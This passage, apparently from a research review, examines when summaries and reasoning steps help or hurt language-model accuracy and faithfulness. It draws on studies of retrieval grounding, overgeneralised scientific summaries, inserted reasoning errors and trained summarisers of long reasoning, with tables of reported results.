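The models became far better at refusing when appropriate. This reduces unfaithfulness, because each correct refusal replaces an answer that the documents couldn't support. However, the improvement mostly concerns missing evidence rather than contradictions.

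The evidence on answerable questions is weaker. After training, recall rose in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and with a 40-word prompt it fell for three of the four models.

Mishra and colleagues also report that, with this short prompt, grounding on answerable questions was at most 0.11 for the untrained models and 0.86 to 0.88 for the trained ones. Much of that gap may come from formatting, because the short prompt doesn't describe how to cite documents, and a claim without a citation counts as ungrounded even if it is true and supported. With more detailed prompts, the plausible ranges for trained and untrained models overlapped in 6 of 8 cases.

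Three models given no further training refused none of the 128 unanswerable questions when they wrote notes on each document, a method called Chain-of-Note. When shown worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, they refused between 32 and 85, depending on the model.

Training on the answers alone also did worse than training on the notes and answers together, at least with the short prompt. But the models trained to write notes produced about ten times as much text, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

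Mishra and colleagues also gave the models the correct type of conflict in advance. The trained models became slightly better at responding in the way that type required, with an average gain of 0.013. In the untrained models, the same information lowered grounding by an average of 0.238, perhaps because they hadn't learned how to use it.

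## When does an intermediate summary make things worse?

Replacing the input with a summary does harm when the summary loses or distorts needed facts often enough to outweigh the benefit of removing noise. If a model already copes well with the raw input, a few bad summaries are enough to make its results worse. Researchers have found that models summarising a text leave out necessary steps, broaden its claims and add details it doesn't contain. Large models usually recover from such errors if they can still see the question, but small ones often don't. The experiments below measured the accuracy of answers or the faithfulness of summaries, but few measured both.

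### A summary can't add information to its source

Suppose a pen costs $1, $2, $3 or $4, all equally likely, and Ana buys six. There are four possible totals, so finding the right one takes two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A text that gives the exact price provides both bits, but a summary that only narrows it to below $3 provides one, leaving two possible totals.

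The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits that an input X supplies about the right answer Y. If a writer produces a summary S from X and nothing else, then:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; X | S)

The last term is the information about the answer that the original contains beyond what is in the summary. It can't be negative, so I(Y; S) is never larger than I(Y; X). This result, called the data-processing inequality, means that no rewriting of the input can increase the information it carries about the answer.

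Summaries have nevertheless raised accuracy in many experiments. The inequality limits what a perfect reader could do, and language models are not perfect readers. Summarising can do part of the work in advance, which makes the remaining information easier to use. Similarly, the number 713 determines its prime factors, but someone given "23 × 31" doesn't have to search for them.

The summary writer can also add knowledge from outside the input, for example that half a dozen is six. If a model summarises the input for itself, it already has that knowledge, so any gain must come from making the computation easier. A stronger model can supply facts that the answering model lacks.

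### How reliable must the summaries be?

Let k be the chance that a summary keeps what the question needs. Let a be the accuracy with a good summary, b the accuracy with a bad one, and c the accuracy on the original text. If the summary replaces the input, overall accuracy is ka + (1 − k)b. Summarising pays only if this exceeds c, which gives:

k > (c − b) / (a − b)

The table uses invented values, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.10.

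| Accuracy on the original text (c) | k must exceed | Largest possible gain | Change in accuracy if k = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.74 | +22 points | +13.5 points |
| 90% | 0.94 | +5 points | −3.5 points |
| 95% | 1.00 | None | −8.5 points |

The same summaries help a model that scores 73% and harm one that scores 90%. The stronger model gains 5 points from each good summary, on average, and loses 80 from each bad one. The last row resembles clean input, where even a perfect summary has no noise to remove. Some strong models lost accuracy on the clean problems in GSM-Noise, but the original problem stayed in the context there.

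Weston and Sukhbaatar's test with opinionated users provides real values for most of these quantities. Accuracy was 62.8% on the original text and 80.3% on the extract alone. It was 82.0% on questions that had never contained an opinion, which we can use as an estimate of a. They didn't measure b. If b was 50%, about 95% of the extracts must have been good, well above the 40% needed to break even. Trivia questions are short, so it was probably easy to keep everything that mattered.

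In practice, k and c are likely to rise and fall together. A model that counts the rulers when working out Ana's bill may also keep them in its summary. Good summaries would therefore help the weakest models most, but those models may also be the worst at writing them.

Appending the summary to the original should raise b, because the model can still use the original. The size of the increase depends on whether the model detects that the summary is wrong.

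### Omitted facts

The more facts a question needs, the harder it is for a summary to keep them all. If a summary keeps each of n needed facts with probability r, independently of the others, then:

k = rⁿ

If a summary keeps each fact independently with probability r = 0.95, the probability k that it keeps all of them is about 0.77 for five facts and 0.60 for ten. For k to reach 0.94 with five facts, r would have to be almost 0.99.

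*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4.1 summarised a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks. When the model first extracted the most important sentences and used them to help write the summary, it left out the final cut, so a reader who followed the summary would end up with chunks. When it summarised sections of the guide separately and then combined the results, it gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for every stick, whereas the guide recommends this length for cooking and allows longer pieces for eating raw. The summary produced by a plain request kept both details.

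Yuan and Zhang chose this example to illustrate the failures, but human raters also gave the extraction method a low score for completeness, 2.77 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for GPT-5. The method had the highest rating for conciseness, so a summary can seem concise because it leaves out something important.

### Claims that become broader

A summary can also keep a finding but drop the conditions attached to it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

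One trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but found no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the period and the result for body mass index. A model given only this summary would have no evidence about whether the drug affects weight, and might well answer that it does.

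The next table gives the share of summaries that contained a generalised conclusion, as reported by Peters and Chin-Yee. It covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained such a conclusion themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
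| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the study, and made the problem worse in every model here except Claude. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, worked better. The odds were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at the more typical 0.7.

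The paper describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio. Such conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and in 76% to 93% of the summaries, depending on the prompt, so they were roughly four to five times as common in the summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew generalised conclusions, but the odds of such a conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

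The definition of overgeneralisation is strict enough to include changing "did not increase" to "does not increase", which would rarely alter an answer. The models also wrote these summaries without being given a question. A model told that the question was about weight might have kept the result for body mass index. The experiment shows that summaries often overgeneralise, but it did not measure how many wrong answers this would cause. The newest models tested date from early 2025.

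### Lost disagreements and sources

A summary that omits a disagreement loses information even when it doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose again that a pen costs $1, $2, $3 or $4. The text gives two of these prices, one right and one wrong, with no sign of which is which. This narrows four possible prices to two, so the text supplies one bit of information. If a model picks one of the two prices at random and writes only that in its summary, the summary supplies about 0.2 bits.

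If the input gives two conflicting prices and the summary keeps only one, a reader who has to guess would be right half the time with either text, so an accuracy score would show no loss. But only a reader with the original could tell that the prices conflict. A summary hides such conflicts when several selections from the input tie for the largest consistent one and it presents one of them as the whole input.

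A summary can also omit the authority and date of a claim's source, which were the most useful clues in the tests of ConflictRAG. Without them, the answering step can no longer weigh one claim against another.

In Yang, Liu and colleagues' study of conflicting passages, the summaries favoured the first passage. A model that answers from such a summary takes on the same bias and can't detect it.

### Does reasoning make summaries more faithful?

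A model might make fewer of these errors if it reasons about a text before summarising it. Yuan and Zhang tested this on eight datasets, including news, dialogue, scientific papers and novels, with 100 documents from each. They compared a plain prompt for GPT-4.1 with eight prompting methods that add steps such as planning, citing evidence or revising a draft. They also tested the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5. They used automatic measures to score how closely each summary resembled a human-written one and how faithful it was to the source.

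With no examples in the prompt, revising drafts repeatedly or choosing the best of several attempts produced the summaries most like the human ones. With two examples, the plain prompt did better than either method. GPT-5's summaries were the most faithful both with and without examples.

Across all 12 methods, those whose summaries more closely resembled the human ones tended to be less faithful (r = −0.685). Yuan and Zhang describe this as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness, but it may be mostly a difference between two groups of methods. The prompting methods all had similar scores, while the reasoning models' summaries were less like the human ones but more faithful. The plain prompt did fairly well on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

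When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason for longer, faithfulness fell on the three datasets they tried, while resemblance stayed about the same. They suggest that the model "over-thinks" the source and fills gaps that it should leave open.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are less clear. On scientific papers, one faithfulness measure, AlignScore, rose from 0.88 without thinking to 0.98 with a budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024. Another measure, SummaC, was lowest with 256 tokens and highest with 1,024. Until one measure is shown to be more reliable, the results don't establish how much thinking is best for a summary.

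Language models may also be unreliable judges of whether a summary is faithful. A GPT-based judge rated all five systems it compared between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while people rated them between 3.98 and 4.42. People also clearly preferred GPT-5 to the extraction method that the judge had ranked slightly higher. A model that checks its own summary could overrate it in the same way.

### Can a model recover from a bad summary?

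A bad summary is an error in an intermediate step. Researchers have inserted errors into models' reasoning to see whether those errors carry through to the answer. The models in these experiments could still see the original question, so the results apply more to adding a summary to the input than to replacing the input with one.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school arithmetic problem and asked them to finish it. They then repeated the test with a fault in those steps. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with correct steps and with faulty ones.

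| Model | False equation | Result in other units | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% | 78% → 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 85% → 74% | 91% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% | 92% → 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 77% | 97% → 97% |
| Mistral Large | 97% → 89% | 97% → 96% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% → 98% | 99% → 96% | 98% → 98% |
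| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 100% → 98% | 98% → 98% |

In one problem, the supplied steps included "42 + 14 = 54". GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 without correcting it and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the steps included "40 − 7 = 89". Gemini 3 Flash recalculated this as 33, labelled the original a typo and reached the right answer.

The missing steps did not reduce the performance of most of the larger models, which could work them out from the question. If a summary that omitted a fact had replaced the question, the models could not have recovered that fact.

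Some of the other results need to be read with care. Many questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may have been correct even though it scored zero. According to the abstract, changing the units reduced even the largest models' accuracy by 20 to 30%, but the results tables show losses of 1 to 8 points for them. The significance marks are also puzzling, since Aravindan and Kejriwal mark a fall of 6 points as significant but not a fall of 35. Differences of a few points therefore deserve little weight.

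These figures suggest how much appending might lower the break-even point. When c is 73%, raising b from the invented 10% to 39%, the figure for Gemma 3 4B with a false equation, lowers the break-even value of k from 0.74 to 0.61. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the inserted errors barely reduced accuracy.

A bad summary may be harder to spot than these errors, though. Anyone who can subtract can see that 40 − 7 isn't 89, but "Ana buys five pens" is plausible, and the model would have to compare it with the original text to discover that she bought six.

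Reasoning models are good at this kind of recovery. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models' own correct reasoning at five points. They inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning on another topic. Each model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

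The models solved nearly all problems in most conditions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones. The test included only problems that every model had already solved, so the results probably overstate how often models would recover on harder ones.

Recovery also took extra reasoning. QwQ-32B's reasoning grew by 18% after a false fact and by 167% after the Wikipedia paragraph. For the smallest model, the increases were 66% and 665%. A bad summary could therefore add a lot of computation even when the final answer is right.

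### A clean rewrite can remove useful doubt

In one of the changes meant to be harmless, von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far without changing its content, and checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand. Accuracy stayed fairly high, but paraphrasing lowered it more consistently than any other change they tested, including adding false facts or random text.

The researchers' explanation is that paraphrasing removed remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in the untouched reasoning, compared with about 7% in the paraphrases and about 8% in what the models wrote next. The models seem to have copied the more confident style and checked their work less.

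Other results fit this explanation only partly. Adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of logic problems that the models reliably solved by 3 percentage points, but adding it after a late one made almost no difference. A single word may be too little to restore a cautious style. Paraphrasing also shortened the reasoning of seven models by 22 to 62%, but more than tripled the length of the other two models' reasoning.

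This matters for summaries because an instruction to write a clean, consistent account encourages this kind of rewriting. A summary could contain every relevant fact and still make the model less careful in the next step. It might be safer to keep phrases such as "the text doesn't make this clear", even if they look untidy.

### Summaries of a model's own reasoning

A model's own reasoning, when long, is a kind of noisy input. It fills the context with drafts, repeated checks and abandoned attempts, most of which no longer matter. Some systems therefore pause the model at intervals to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary.

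In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) tested whether the summary itself helps or shortening the context is enough. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model a list of 64 multiplication problems to solve in order. After every 2,048 tokens, they removed its reasoning and left only the list and up to 256 tokens of other text.

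| What the model kept besides the list | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All of its reasoning | 46.9% |
| The latest 256 tokens, copied | 74.0% |
| The first 100 tokens and the latest 156, copied | 70.7% |
| The latest 128 tokens and an untrained model's summary | 72.9% |
| The latest 128 tokens and a trained model's summary | 82.2% |
| The latest 128 tokens and an accurate progress report written by a program | 87.5% |

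Deleting most of the reasoning raised accuracy by 27 points. An ordinary summary gave no further benefit, scoring about a point below copying. Without the copying test, a reader might have credited the summary with an improvement that came from the shorter context. The trained summary scored about 8 points above copying.

In one run, the untrained summary mentioned only Problem 13, the multiplication in progress. The reasoning model finished it, gave the result as its final answer and stopped, although its input still included the full list of problems. With untrained summaries, 8.6% of runs ended this way, compared with 1.0% with trained ones.

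The training rewards summaries that leave the model's next words unchanged. The researchers first sample continuations from the full reasoning. For each token in a continuation, they calculate:

Δ = log P(token | summary) − log P(token | full reasoning)

Both probabilities are also conditioned on the question, the retained text and the earlier tokens of the continuation. A negative Δ means the summary has made the token less likely, probably because something useful is missing. The reward penalises negative values, with more weight on tokens that recent text alone predicts poorly. Without that weighting, the summariser would learn to copy the end of the reasoning. The aim is similar to making I(Y; X | S) small, but the method uses the model's own next words in place of the right answer, so it needs no correct answers.

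Cao and Xie then tested a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and three kinds of puzzle: Zebra (deducing who lives in which house), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling in a number grid). They also used a program to check which numbers, grid entries and moves each summary contained. The last two columns compare untrained and trained summaries.

| Task | Accuracy: no summary | Untrained summary | Trained summary | Items kept from the reasoning | Summary items missing from the reasoning or inconsistent with it |
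|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.4% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 22% → 27% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Zebra | 48.1% | 51.5% | 54.6% | 23% → 38% | 20.7% → 6.7% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 53% → 59% | 3.3% → 0.9% |
| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 34.2% | 46.1% | 33% → 57% | 12.3% → 2.4% |

The untrained summaries lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on Sokoban and 11 on Futoshiki. They raised it by almost 5 points on mathematics, even though nearly 30% of their items there were unfaithful. The rate of unfaithful items therefore doesn't predict how much harm a summary will do, probably because a model can often redo a lost calculation, whereas a number grid depends on many earlier decisions that are tedious to reconstruct. The program looked for different items in each task, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

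Very short summaries sometimes lowered accuracy. When the researchers trained a summariser only to stay within its length limit, its typical summary shrank to 139 tokens. Accuracy on one set of competition problems fell to 48.1%, compared with 53.4% when the model had no summary. The shortest summaries in *Highlight-Then-Summarize* also lowered accuracy slightly.

Each method could use 32,000 tokens of reasoning, not counting the tokens in its summaries, which gives summarising a small advantage. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the full procedure's lead in accuracy over uninterrupted reasoning grew to 8 points. Extra computation can't explain that lead, because the procedure used less computation per mathematics problem. At that limit, untrained summaries did as well as trained ones on mathematics but still did worse than no summary on Sokoban and Futoshiki.

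Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, argue for discarding old reasoning without summarising it. Their method keeps only the original instructions and the latest few thousand tokens. When solving ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, for example, a model no longer needs its working for 42 + 84 once it has the result. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, the method gave better accuracy for the time spent than keeping the model's own summaries of up to 256 tokens. Much of the advantage came from not having to write and reread summaries, so the result is more about efficiency than about the best accuracy that summaries can reach.

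Discarding old text works badly when the model still needs some of it. On Sokoban, a method that kept only a short opening passage and the latest reasoning scored 35.7%, compared with 41.6% for trained summaries. Cao and Xie found that the retained text often lacked the coordinate system and the positions of the targets, which the model had worked out early.

Summaries can also preserve mistakes. In a rival method that Cao and Xie tested, the model makes several complete attempts at a problem and passes a summary from each to the next. On Futoshiki puzzles, the model sometimes wrongly concluded that there was no solution, and later attempts repeated the mistake from the summary. Later attempts also replaced correct answers with wrong ones. With eight attempts, the method scored about 6 points below the trained summaries, but if it had stopped at its first complete answer, it would have scored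 almost 3 points above them.
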